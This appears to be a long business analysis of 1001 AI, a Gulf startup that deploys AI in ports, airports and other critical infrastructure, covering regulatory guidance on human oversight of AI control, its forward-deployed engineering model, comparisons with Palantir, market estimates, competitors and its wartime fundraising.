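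CISA and its partners recommend that operators set thresholds at which a system reverts to conventional automation or manual control. For a planning system, the obvious fallback is to keep the last approved plan and let people change it by hand. Stopping the software until someone can intervene is not always safe, because ships keep arriving in the meantime.

The fallback also needs people who still know how to do the job. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This complicates the business case, because much of the measured benefit of such software comes from needing fewer planners. The container terminal in Xiamen went from three planners to one part-time planner, who may have little practice in building a full day's plan by hand. An operator could maintain the skill by having staff plan without the software one day a month,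 though that day's plan would be slightly worse.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

The international guidance is all voluntary, so it doesn't require any government to approve 1001's list of permitted actions. CISA and its partners published the most detailed official advice on the subject in December 2025. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so none of them has authority over a Gulf operator, but their advice covers the kind of site where 1001 wants to work.

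The agencies' guidance covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It is stricter about software that controls equipment than about software that only gives advice. Operators can handle advice through their existing procedures for approving changes. With active control, a problem can grow before anyone notices it, so the agencies recommend limiting such control unless a person is in the loop.

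They also prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out to the AI but the AI has no permanent access to the network. This would suit a version of 1001's software that only makes recommendations. It is difficult to combine with execution, because software that can open a valve or move a crane needs a route into the network, which an attacker could also use. Reassigning a cleaning crew fits the advice much more easily, since it may need only a message to the crew's phones.

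The May 2026 guidance on agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, probably because even a routine task can include a dangerous step, such as deleting a record. On that reading, a language-model agent could dispatch cleaning crews but should have no authority over a port's berths or a plant's power supply.

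The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is preparing further guidance, a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined the profile in April.

### Rules in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no law specifically about AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The government consulted on a draft "Global AI Hub Law" in 2025, but it dealt with foreign data stored in the kingdom, not with what an AI system may do. An airport's ordinary safety duties still apply when software makes the decision. The other Gulf states make their own rules, so an arrangement acceptable in Jeddah may not be acceptable in Doha or Dubai.

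The closest thing to a Saudi rulebook is the National AI Risk Management Framework from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). SDAIA published it in April 2026, according to *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* by the law firm Gowling WLG, and Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported its official launch in July. The framework covers every public and private organisation in the kingdom, but Gowling WLG describes it as a flexible guide rather than a rigid set of technical rules.

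Under the framework, each organisation defines how much a system does by itself and where a person must check it. It then rates each risk from 1 to 4 for both likelihood and impact, and multiplies the two numbers. This is a reasonable way to rank a long list of risks, but a poor way to decide how much autonomy to allow. A crew will almost certainly go to the wrong gate within a year, but this does little harm, so the risk scores 4 × 1 = 4. A power cut that endangers the public might have less than a 1% chance of happening in a year but would be catastrophic, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. Both count as medium risks, although the airport can safely leave only the first to software.

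An operator should therefore also ask whether anyone could undo the action in time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rating reversibility alongside likelihood and impact. SDAIA's impact rating similarly takes account of how quickly people can fix the harm, but the final score doesn't show this separately.

Gowling WLG expects the framework to influence future decisions on enforcement and liability, so Saudi operators have a reason to follow it even though it is only a guide. Under the framework, an operator can transfer some of the risk to a supplier such as 1001 by contract, but it keeps its own duty to govern the system. If 1001's software sends the Noor to the wrong berth, the port will still have to explain why it let the software decide.

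## Engineers placed with the customer, and whether the work can scale

1001 starts a project by sending its engineers to work in the operator's offices. The industry calls them "forward-deployed engineers", and the role began at Palantir. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes a software engineer who alternates between the customer's team and the supplier's product team. The arrangement suits software that depends on old databases and planners' unwritten habits, but engineers are expensive. Whether 1001 becomes a software company or a consultancy depends on how much of the engineers' work it can reuse.

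### A deployment from first visit to daily use

If a port hired 1001, a deployment lead and a few engineers would first spend time with the berth planners, crane supervisors and gate staff. Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that the aim is to learn how an organisation actually operates, which may differ from its diagrams and presentations. For example, the official procedure may require planners to record every change in the berth system, while in practice they agree most changes by phone and update the system later.

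The team then chooses a first use case with the operations staff, such as reassigning berths when a ship is late. The deployment lead writes down what the first version must do and how the port will measure success, such as a fall in the average wait from ten hours to eight. In its advertisement for this job, 1001 AI makes the same person responsible for the measure of success and the amount of work, so the supplier helps set the standard the customer will judge it by.

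Next, the engineers build a narrow first version using the port's real data, which exposes problems such as missing arrival times that a quicker demonstration with tidy sample data would hide. Planners try the software and complain about it, and the engineers change it until the planners are willing to use it for real ships. 1001 AI's *Head of Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026) describes a job that includes responsibility for all of this, from the first conversation with the customer to the day the system goes live.

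After that, 1001 wants to extend the system to other parts of the organisation. The second use case might be rescheduling trucks, which needs much of the same live model.

The engineers stay only temporarily, according to Semafor, so somebody else has to maintain the software after they leave. The advertisements for the three deployment jobs don't mention training the operator's own engineers to take over. Unless the contract provides for a handover, the port may keep depending on 1001 for repairs.

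### Who 1001 was hiring

Two more openings, for the head of embedded engineering and for 1001 AI's *Full-Stack Engineer* (2026), brought the number of jobs that the company advertised in July and August 2026 to at least nine. (A full-stack engineer builds both the screens that people use and the software behind them.)

| Job | Place | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment lead | Dubai | Decides with the customer what to build |
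| Embedded engineer | Doha | Builds and installs it at the customer's site |
| Head of embedded engineering | Doha | Does the same work, coaches the others and decides what to reuse |
| Senior applied AI engineer | Doha | Turns prototypes into reliable features for several customers at once |
| Machine learning engineer | Doha or London | Develops and tests the models |
| Machine learning infrastructure engineer | Doha | Keeps the models running |
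| Senior product engineer and two full-stack engineers | Doha | Build the application and its screens |

Only the first three jobs mainly involve working with customers. The others are on the central team, which builds things that several customers can share. This mix suggests that 1001 wants to be a software company, since a consultancy would hire mostly for customer work. But the advertisements show only which jobs 1001 wanted to fill, and it may have hired several people for one job and nobody for another.

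Eight of the nine jobs were in Doha, which is a little surprising. None was in Saudi Arabia, one of 1001's three priority markets, although the company was adding staff there by December. A large customer in Qatar or government incentives would explain the choice, but 1001 has not given a reason.

The embedded engineers can also be fairly junior. 1001 AI asks for two to four years of experience, compared with at least six for the senior applied AI engineer on its central team. Junior engineers are cheaper and easier to find, but they would be advising managers who have run a port for decades.

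### Consulting or software?

A consultancy sells its employees' time, so doubling its income takes roughly twice as many employees or much higher fees. A software company spends heavily to write a program once and can then sell it again at low cost. *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (Peng, 2020) places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and notes that investors value businesses at the software end far more highly. 1001 begins each new kind of project near the consulting end because its engineers have to investigate the problem before they can build anything.

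Whether 1001's work can scale depends on how much of what it builds for one customer can be reused for the next. Suppose a first use case takes five engineers 16 weeks, or 80 engineer-weeks. A company with 20 engineers, each working 48 weeks a year, has 960 engineer-weeks, enough for 12 new customers a year. If 80% of the work carried over from earlier customers, each new one would need only 16 engineer-weeks, and the same staff could take on 60. They would actually manage fewer, because live systems need maintenance. If each system took half a day of an engineer's time a week, 60 systems would need six full-time engineers.

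1001 describes this choice in its advertisement for the head of embedded engineering, where a key part of the job is "distinguishing a one-off customer request from a pattern worth making reusable". For example, a port may ask for a warning when two ships full of refrigerated containers would overload the nearby power sockets. Writing the rule for that port alone would be quickest. A version that any port could adjust would take longer, and would be worth the extra time only if other ports wanted it. A company that always chooses the quick version may end up maintaining twenty slightly different programs, but if it always generalises, it will build a lot that nobody else uses.

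The embedded engineers have to make the same choice, so that "each deployment makes the next one faster", as 1001 AI puts it. They may also install products the company has already built for other customers. By July, then, 1001 apparently had products it considered reusable, though it didn't name them or say how many customers used them.

Much of the work done for one container port could carry over to another, including the berth optimiser and the connection to a common brand of terminal operating system, but the planners' unwritten rules and the meanings of old database columns would not. Less would carry over from a port to an airline, so 1001's wide range of sectors makes reuse harder than for a company that sold only to ports.

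Ownership could limit reuse too. In 2020, Palantir warned investors that many customers were used to buying custom software and owning the intellectual property in it, as Peng notes. Gulf operators attracted by 1001's promise of local ownership may want the same. If a port exclusively owned the code, 1001 couldn't sell it to the next port. A contract could solve this by giving the port a permanent copy that it may modify, while 1001 keeps the right to reuse the general parts. The port might still object if its planners' knowledge helped a rival.

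AI coding tools, which 1001 AI expects its engineers to use, make reusing code less important. If a model can write a custom screen in an afternoon, building a similar one for another customer takes little work. But people still have to get access to the data, learn how the port works and win the planners' trust. Faster coding also helps 1001's competitors, and may lead some operators to build the system themselves.

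### Sixteen weeks, then four

Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that the first use case takes around 16 weeks, and the second and third take roughly four each because they use the same live model. At that rate, three use cases would take about 24 weeks, instead of 48 if each took as long as the first. If later ones also took four weeks, ten would take about 52 weeks instead of 160.

A large drop is plausible, because much of the work in the first project is connecting systems and matching their records. But the second use case will be quick only if it needs mostly the same data, as rescheduling trucks after a berth change would. Cutting the port's electricity bill would probably take longer, because the engineers would first have to connect the meters and learn how the port uses power.

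The figures probably come from very few projects, and the four-week figure may be partly a target. 1001 was less than a year old when Abu-Ghazaleh gave the figures in July 2026, so one team would barely have had time to complete two sets of three use cases, even if it had started the day the company was founded. At the end of that month, 1001 was still looking for someone to help build its "deployment playbook".

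The more serious limitation is that the figures show reuse within one customer but not across customers. If every new port needs 16 weeks for its first use case, the tenth customer will take as long to start as the first. Three customers with three use cases each would then take 72 weeks of a team's time. If the second and third customers could start in eight weeks, the total would fall to 56. To show that it is becoming a software company, 1001 would need to publish how long the first use case took at its second, fifth and tenth customers, which it has not done.

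Reuse within one customer is still worth a lot in the Gulf, which has a few very large operators. An airline that buys ten use cases could be a better customer than five airlines that buy one each.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

In the same interview, Abu-Ghazaleh said that "ninety-five percent of AI never reaches production", meaning it never gets into daily use. He gave no source, but the figure probably comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues for MIT NANDA, a project on AI agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Fortune article (2025) made the figure famous.

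Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They called their findings preliminary. The 95% figure is based on a count of organisations, of which 60% had evaluated custom generative AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into production. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

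So 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) points out that among those that did, one in four succeeded. He also notes that 5% of 52 organisations is only two or three, so the true rate could easily be three times higher or lower.

Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) also criticizes the report for giving the 95% figure without the data behind it. Penn's *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (2025) points out that the observation period was six months, so a project that needed seven would not count as a success. There was also a conflict of interest, because the report recommends AI agent technology as the remedy and, according to Wiblin, all four people behind it were developing or selling such technology.

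Abu-Ghazaleh's version is broader than the report, which covered custom generative AI tools, not AI as a whole. Software like Xiamen's berth planner, which uses mathematical optimisation, would not be counted. "Never" is also too strong for a six-month study, and the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The figure is not useful to an operator deciding whether to hire 1001.

Two other findings in the report are more relevant to 1001, though they have the same weaknesses. Projects with outside partners succeeded about twice as often as internal ones, but that may be because organisations gave outsiders the better-funded projects.

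The other finding is that companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. 1001's intended customers are mostly at least that large, so 16 weeks would be unusually fast. Embedded engineers might make that possible, or Abu-Ghazaleh's figure might leave out the time needed for contracts and security approvals.

The argument for embedding engineers doesn't depend on the 95% figure. MIT NANDA blames many failures on tools that didn't fit people's daily work, and an engineer sitting beside a planner is well placed to notice a poor fit. However, the most common obstacle in its survey was unwillingness to adopt new tools, which better software can only partly overcome.

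### Palantir's record

Palantir, founded in 2003, has the longest record with this method. Until 2016 it had more embedded engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz. One embedded engineer worked on an Airbus final assembly line.

The method was expensive. Palantir lost $579.6 million on revenue of $742.6 million in 2019, according to its *Registration Statement on Form S-1*, the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 67%. That is high enough for a software company, but Peng noticed that sales and marketing used up almost all of the gross profit. He guessed that much of this "sales" work was really consulting, in which staff figured out each customer's problem and data. Anyone who sees 1001's accounts should check where it records the cost of its embedded engineers, because recording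 that cost under sales would improve the gross margin without saving any money.

Palantir then cut the average time to install its software and begin work with a new customer more than five-fold in a year, to 14 days in the second quarter of 2020. 1001 has not published a similar average across its customers. The 14 days can't be compared with 1001's 16 weeks, because Palantir counted only the time until work with the customer began. Palantir was also about to list its shares, which gave it a reason to choose a flattering measure, but its financial results improved too. In the first half of 2020, revenue grew by 49% while the net loss fell from $280.5 million to $164.7 million.

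By the third quarter of that year, Palantir (2020) had a contribution margin of 56%. This measure also subtracts sales and marketing costs, so moving engineers into the sales budget can't improve it, though it doesn't subtract pay in shares.

Most of Palantir's growth came from selling more to existing customers. They provided more than 95% of its revenue in 2020, up to September, according to Fortune (2020). In 2019 its twenty largest customers paid an average of $24.8 million each, which together made up about two-thirds of its revenue. This is good news for 1001, because it shows that reuse within a few large organisations can support a big business.

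Palantir's revenue has since grown much faster than its staff, passing the main test of a software company. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue rose 63% from a year earlier while headcount barely grew, according to Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A year later it rose another 96%, to $2.3 billion, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). Revenue from US companies grew by 148%, but the total value of contracts grew by only 6%, so revenue growth may slow.

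The Information (2026) notes that Palantir doesn't develop its own large language models. Palantir still generated $2.1 billion in operating cash in the first half of 2026 from software that works on top of other companies' AI. 1001 could therefore build a very profitable business without training its own large language model.

Expecting the same result from 1001 would be a mistake. Palantir took about twenty years to reach its first annual profit, and the $39 million 1001 has raised is less than Palantir lost in an average month of 2019. Embedded engineers also can't explain all of Palantir's success, because it was growing only 13% a year in mid-2023, before its sales of AI software took off. Palantir's example shows that a company can move from embedded engineers to scalable software, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and companies that tried the same method and remained small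 consultancies get much less attention.

### The large AI companies adopt the method

In May, OpenAI launched a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). It also agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which would add about 150 embedded engineers and deployment specialists. Its approach is very close to 1001's. A typical project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. OpenAI's engineers and the customer then choose a few priorities, and the engineers build the systems inside the organisation.

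A second acquisition in July took OpenAI's team into the hundreds (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business announced a $1 billion organisation to place thousands of engineers with customers (TechRadar, *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*). Anthropic and several investment firms created Ode, which has about 160 engineers (Parekh, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, 2026). Google was also hiring for the role (Liang, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, 2026).

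All this spending shows that AI companies see installation as a major obstacle to selling AI, but not that the work can scale. OpenAI could lose money on its engineers and still profit if customers then paid to use its models for years. 1001 isn't known to sell a model of its own, so its fees for software and engineering have to cover the cost of the engineers it sends to customers. The consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini also invested in OpenAI's new business, which suggests they expect it to look a lot like their own.

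The rush also makes hiring harder. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) reports that US employers posted more than 7,300 advertisements for embedded engineers in the first nine months of 2026. Nazarova recommends that companies rent engineers for their first deployments, but her firm offers engineers for hire and would benefit from that advice. 1001 would find it hard to follow because it learns how ports and airlines work during its first deployments, and rented engineers would take much of that knowledge with them.

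## The case for investing, and the case against

Lux Capital and the other investors have not published a detailed case for backing 1001, but the June release and Abu-Ghazaleh's interviews imply one. The argument is that Gulf infrastructure wastes a great deal of money and AI can recover much of it, that Gulf operators will buy that AI from a young company, and that products that work there will then sell abroad. The claims about waste and AI are fairly easy to believe, but the investors' return depends more on whether operators will buy from 1001 and how much of the savings the company can keep.

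### How much the Gulf wastes

Abu-Ghazaleh's estimate of more than $10 billion in waste covered only a few industries in markets such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. He gave no period in the October 2025 interview that PYMNTS quotes, but Wamda describes the figure as an annual loss in its summary of the seed round. The period matters because $10 billion a year would be a much larger market than $10 billion spread over a decade of projects.

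Even as an annual figure, the waste estimate is plausible. It would be about 0.6% of the combined Gulf economy, which the McKinsey estimate cited by 1001 implies is $1.7 trillion. The true waste could easily be larger.

However, software can't recover all of the $10 billion. Some of what looks like waste is useful spare capacity, such as an empty berth that lets a port take a late ship on a busy day. Part of the total also comes from construction, which 1001 left out of its June list of sectors. Abu-Ghazaleh did not say how much, but he told the same interviewer that 90% of the region's largest projects run late or over budget, so construction's share may be large.

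McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries* (2023) suggests why construction might be a hard industry to start in. Many Middle Eastern construction companies couldn't yet collect the data that AI needs, or lacked the skills to combine the data they had. Small subcontractors without the necessary sensors do much of the work. 1001 may have run into the same problem.

### Where the $150 billion comes from

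In its June release on Wamda, 1001 cites a McKinsey estimate that wider use of AI could add up to $150 billion to Gulf economies, about 9% of their combined GDP. The estimate comes from *The potential value of AI*, an article McKinsey published in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released and almost four years before 1001 cited it.

McKinsey first picks the uses of AI that matter most in each sector, such as predicting when machines will need repairs. It then estimates how much these uses raise an average company's operating profit. Finally, it applies the same percentage to every company in the sector and adds up the sector totals.

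McKinsey uses a hypothetical manufacturing sector as an example. Companies in the sector make $10 billion in operating profit, half of the $20 billion the sector contributes to GDP. If AI raises one company's profit by 10%, McKinsey assumes it can do the same for all of them. Profits would then rise by $1 billion, which would raise the sector's contribution to GDP by 5%.

The last step is the weakest. A port that plans its berths better than its neighbour can win ships from it, but not if the neighbour improves equally. Both ports may also have to pass some of their savings on to shipping lines through lower charges. The economy still benefits, but the ports' profits rise by less than the calculation assumes. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

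The $150 billion estimate may be too low in other ways. In 2023 McKinsey warned that fast progress in AI could soon make it outdated. McKinsey's *The state of gen AI in the Middle East’s GCC countries* (2024) put the value of generative AI at another $21 billion to $35 billion a year. Models have improved greatly since then, so the $150 billion is now best read as a sign of a large opportunity rather than a measurement.

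The release adds that critical infrastructure is "among the highest-value opportunities". The text of the 2022 article gives no figure for critical infrastructure. It puts the largest gains relative to size in manufacturing (15% of the sector's GDP) and the public sector (12%), and it forecasts significant value in oil and gas because of that sector's size. Some of this fits 1001's plans, but the public-sector gains include catching tax evasion and incorrect benefit payments, which are unrelated to ports or airports.

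### From savings to revenue

A gain to the whole economy is also different from a supplier's revenue. If better planning saves a port $10 million a year, the port might pay $2 million for the software and keep the rest. McKinsey would count all $10 million as value, while 1001 would earn at most $2 million, and only if it won the contract over its competitors.

The table compares a cautious and an optimistic future for 1001 in the Gulf, using fractions that are guesses. The cautious case assumes that AI recovers 15% of the $10 billion of annual waste, about the same percentage by which average waiting time fell at the container terminal in Xiamen, and that 1001 gets a tenth of that market. The optimistic case assumes that 1001 installs ten use cases worth $100 million a year each, the amount Abu-Ghazaleh says a single one can generate. In both cases, 1001 charges a fifth of the savings, and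 investors value the company at ten times its annual revenue.

| | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' annual savings | $150 million | $1 billion |
| 1001's annual revenue | $30 million | $200 million |
| Value of the company | $300 million | $2 billion |

If the Series A valued 1001 at $200 million, the investors' shares would be worth 1.5 times what they paid in the cautious case and ten times in the optimistic one, before later rounds diluted their stakes. Venture investors expect many of their companies to fail, so they need the successful ones to return far more than 1.5 times. The Gulf alone is therefore enough only if 1001 can find use cases worth something like $100 million.

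Such use cases probably exist in oil. An industry expert told McKinsey in 2023 that a few refineries were using machine learning to optimise their whole process and saving up to $1 a barrel. At that rate, a refinery that processes 400,000 barrels a day would save up to $146 million a year. This is the best independent support for Abu-Ghazaleh's claim, though it is one expert's upper figure and isn't evidence about 1001's own software.

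Savings of $100 million seem less plausible at a single port, because the savings in the published studies are much smaller. In December Abu-Ghazaleh described strong demand from aviation, ports and logistics, so 1001 may be selling mostly to customers with less to save than a refinery. A large airline is the most likely exception.

"Value" can also include extra capacity that a customer never uses. An executive at a UAE utility told McKinsey in 2024 that the company had implemented hundreds of generative AI use cases and claimed "gazillions in impact", but "I still can't see that on my P&L". Before paying a share of the savings, an operator should agree with 1001 on which line of the operator's accounts will change.

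### Will Gulf operators buy?

Gulf governments are pushing businesses to adopt AI, Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor, and official targets support this claim. Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE wants 40% by 2031, according to Hancock. The UAE's target is more than four times McKinsey's 9% figure for the region, so it is better understood as a political signal than as a forecast.

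McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries*, based on a 2025 survey, found that 84% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, up from 62% two years earlier. It also found that 89% planned to increase their AI budgets in the coming year.

But only 31% were scaling AI or had fully deployed it, and only 11% had both reached that stage and attributed at least 5% of their earnings to AI. This could be good news for investors, since organisations that have money to spend but have gained little from AI may want outside help. It could also mean that Gulf companies start AI projects to please a ministry or a board and then lose interest. 1001 would earn fees from such projects, but few would grow into the long contracts that its investors need.

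The survey is small. AI has also improved a great deal since 2025, so the share of organisations getting real value from it is probably higher now. The obstacles may have changed less. Interviewees repeatedly told McKinsey that the main barrier was resistance to change, and better models don't make a berth planner more willing to give up a familiar method.

Being young also makes it harder for 1001 to win the customers it wants. Ports, airports and national energy companies usually buy through tenders and security reviews, which favour suppliers with several years of accounts and a list of similar customers, and 1001 has neither. Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that one of Saudi Arabia's advantages is its ability to move quickly "when institutions are aligned". That condition is hard to meet for software that connects a port with customs, hauliers and railways. An operator may let 1001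 start with a small paid trial that needs less approval, but the operator will still need the slower approvals to use the software everywhere.

1001 can at least afford to wait, since it has spent so little of its money. Many startups of its age would run out of cash during an eighteen-month tender.

### Competitors

More companies are already moving into applied AI in the Middle East, although Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor it was "a bit of a green space", meaning that few companies were there yet.

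Palantir is the most obvious rival because its product is similar, and its revenue in one recent quarter was almost 60 times all the money 1001 has raised. G42's subsidiary Presight already works for Abu Dhabi's national oil company and can make much the same promise of local control, at least in the UAE.

BigBear.ai, an American company that sells AI for national security, is moving into ports. Abu Dhabi's ports company, AD Ports Group (2026), announced in January that its digital arm, Maqta Technologies, had signed a partnership with BigBear.ai's UAE business. The two will "explore" building customs and border control systems and selling them to port operators and governments worldwide. BigBear.ai had opened an office in Abu Dhabi the month before.

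The announcement gives no contract value and commits nobody to buying anything. Customs inspection is also a different job from planning berths, so 1001 could still sell to AD Ports, Abu Dhabi's ports company. But the deal is awkward for 1001's sales pitch because it suggests that some operators care more about expertise than about where a supplier comes from. AD Ports was willing to work on border systems, which are among the most sensitive port software, with a company based in Virginia and run by a former acting head of the US Department of Homeland Security. The deal came before Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, however, and a Gulf operator might be more cautious now.

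Maqta may be the more serious threat. Its software already connects the organisations in a port and clears goods through customs, so it holds data that 1001 would need. A large operator with its own technology company has less reason to hire a startup. Saudi Aramco has similarly used decades of its own data to build a large generative AI model that helps analyse drilling plans, according to McKinsey's 2025 survey report.

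Scale AI is also a competitor, though Abu-Ghazaleh used to work there and would know how it operates. Qatar signed a five-year agreement with Scale in 2024 to spread AI through its government. 1001 advertised most of its summer jobs in Doha, so the two companies may be competing for the same officials' attention.

1001's best chance is probably to be more specialised than Palantir and more independent than Presight or Maqta. A port in Jeddah may not want to give its operating data to a company owned by a rival port in Abu Dhabi. Independence helps 1001 only if customers see it as neutral, and its new Saudi shareholder could make that harder.

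### A shareholder that also owns customers

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is connected to 1001 in several ways. It owns Sanabil, which invested in the Series A. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, it has also owned 51% of Humain, the Saudi AI company, since Saudi Aramco acquired the rest in November. PIF also set up some of the companies that 1001 would most like as customers, including the airline Riyadh Air and the developer of King Salman International Airport.

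Abu-Ghazaleh said in December that 1001 was in talks with Humain "to explore opportunities and areas of cooperation", but he didn't announce an agreement. Humain builds data centres and cloud services, so the simplest arrangement would be for 1001 to run its software on Humain's computers. That would give Saudi customers a domestic alternative to an American cloud, though the chips would probably still be American. Humain could also sell 1001's software alongside its own services, or build something similar.

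These connections could help 1001 reach customers. A manager at a PIF company may be more willing to meet a startup that another part of the fund has already examined, and Aramco, Humain's other owner, could itself be a customer. Sanabil's public endorsement can also help, since 1001 has never named a customer. In the June release, a Sanabil spokesperson said the startup was "well positioned to become a key sovereign AI partner" for institutions across critical infrastructure.

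The same connections would make its early sales harder to interpret. Suppose 1001 announced contracts with Humain, a Saudi airline and a new Saudi airport. If the PIF controlled all three, one decision at the fund might explain all the contracts, even though three organisations would appear to have compared the available products and chosen 1001's. A single contract with a port in Oman, won against Palantir in an open tender, would be stronger evidence of the product's quality.

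There is no sign that the PIF has told any company to buy from 1001, and it would have little financial reason to. If Sanabil owned 5% of 1001, the fund's share of every dollar a PIF company paid 1001 would be only five cents. Policy is a more likely motive, because Saudi Arabia wants a domestic AI industry and might accept a slightly worse product to get one. That would be a legitimate choice for a government, and 1001's investors would still earn money from it, but it wouldn't show that operators elsewhere would make the same choice.

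Renewals would be much better evidence than first contracts that 1001's software works. An airport might try the software because a shareholder made an introduction, but its staff are unlikely to keep using bad planning software for three years to please that shareholder.

### Did the war affect the fundraising?

Abu-Ghazaleh said the Iran war had "zero impact" on the fundraising talks, which looks surprising given the regional figures. Two weeks after 1001's announcement, Semafor's *Middle East venture capital collapses as international investors retreat* (2026) reported that the number of deals in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) had fallen to a five-year low, based on data from MAGNiTT, a Dubai company that tracks startup investment.

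MAGNiTT's *MENA Venture Capital* (2026) counts 214 deals in the first half of the year, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Funding fell less, by 22% to $1.35 billion, because two very large rounds brought in $480 million. The number of international investors dropped from 181 to 95. Wamda puts total funding for the half higher, at $1.7 billion, but the two organisations don't count exactly the same things. Arab News reported that funding in Saudi Arabia fell 74% to $219 million.

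These figures are a poor test of the war's effect, since they include two months before it began on 28 February and compare 2026 with an unusually strong year. MAGNiTT's *Five Months On* (2026) makes a better comparison, setting March to July against the five months before. Total funding fell by 27% and the number of deals by 34%. Early-stage funding fell most, by 72%, but Series A funding, the kind 1001 raised, fell by only 4%, to $215 million.

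That makes Abu-Ghazaleh's statement much more plausible, although 1001's own round may partly explain why the figure held up. If MAGNiTT counted the $30 million, the other Series A rounds together raised $185 million, about 17% less than in the previous five months. The difference between a 4% fall and a 17% fall is not very informative when it depends on one deal.

Timing probably helped 1001 as well. Venture deals in the region typically take six to nine months from decision to closing, according to MAGNiTT. On that schedule, investors in a round announced at the end of June would have decided in the last quarter of 2025, before the war and soon after 1001's seed round. Lux already owned shares and could have moved faster. Either way, the investors did not withdraw during the four months of war before the announcement.

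The war could still have affected the deal without stopping it. Investors might have demanded a lower price, or someone who would have joined in January might have declined in April. Nobody outside the talks can check, because 1001 has not disclosed its valuation. The claim of "zero impact" is therefore believable if it means the round went ahead as planned, but it remains unproven that the terms were as good as they would have been in peacetime.

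Later figures are too erratic to settle the matter, because a handful of large deals can determine a month's total. MENA startup funding fell from $1.1 billion in September to $40 million in October, according to Abdel Azim's *MENA startup funding plunges 96% to $40 million in October 2026* (2026). It rose to $681.1 million in November, but two-thirds of that was debt, including $400 million for the Saudi financial company Tamara (Abdel Azim, *MENA startup funding surges to $681 million as Saudi Arabia drives recovery*, 2026).

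The war may matter more to 1001's investors when they want to sell. Mergers and acquisitions of startups in the region fell by 56%, to 16, in the first half of the year, according to Semafor. Selling 1001 is also difficult because its customers are paying partly for freedom from foreign control. A sale to Palantir or Microsoft might bring the highest price, but it could drive those customers away. A group backed by a Gulf state would be a more suitable buyer, but there are only a few. A stock market listing would avoid the problem, but 1001 would need many more years and much more revenue first.

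### Did trouble in the Strait of Hormuz raise demand?

Abu-Ghazaleh linked the extra demand he saw during the war to the region's efforts to depend less on the Strait of Hormuz. He gave no figures for enquiries or contracts, so the claim is untested.

It makes sense for some operators. Cargo that avoids the strait has to go through ports outside it, such as Jeddah on the Red Sea, Fujairah in the UAE or Sohar in Oman, and often continues by truck. A port that suddenly receives many more ships has a harder planning problem and more money to solve it with. Its old habits may also be less useful, since its planners have never dealt with so much traffic.

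The war could instead reduce demand from ports inside the Gulf. If ships stay away, a port has empty berths and falling income, and it can easily postpone buying berth-planning software. Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain have no ports outside the strait. The war may therefore have moved demand from one coast to another as much as it increased the total.

In December, Abu-Ghazaleh reported similar demand in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If Hormuz were the main reason for buying, demand should be stronger in Saudi Arabia, which has a long Red Sea coast, than in Qatar, which has none. His remarks are therefore weak evidence that government pressure and general enthusiasm for AI matter more than shipping routes, though a Qatari company might want AI for a different reason, such as cutting costs while trade is slow.

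A proper test would compare monthly ship arrivals at each port since February with the dates of 1001's contracts, but the company has not published any of those dates.

### How the round compares with others

1001's round was large for a Gulf AI startup but small compared with what Gulf states spend on AI. AI companies raised $678 million in the first half of 2026, half of the region's startup funding, according to Middle East AI News. Their share was 22% a year earlier. MENA Startup Digest's *AI Startups Capture $678M, Half of MENA VC Funding in H1 2026* reports that the number of AI deals fell from 121 to 53 over the same period.

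About five of those deals, or 9%, were worth $20 million or more, and they accounted for 82% of the money. 1001's $30 million would put it in this group. The other 48 or so companies shared about $122 million, an average of $2.5 million each.

The closest comparison by subject is CNTXT AI, which raised $60 million to "deploy sovereign AI globally", according to Middle East AI News' *1001 raises $30 million to build sovereign AI for the GCC*. The startup 009, which automates government processes, raised a much smaller $1.4 million in November, according to Arab News' *Startup Wrap* (2026). Hancock reports that Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February.

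| Comparison | Amount | Size of 1001's round |
|---|---|---|
| 009's round, November 2026 | $1.4 million | 21 times as large |
| Median startup deal in MENA, first half of 2026 | $2.0 million | 15 times as large |
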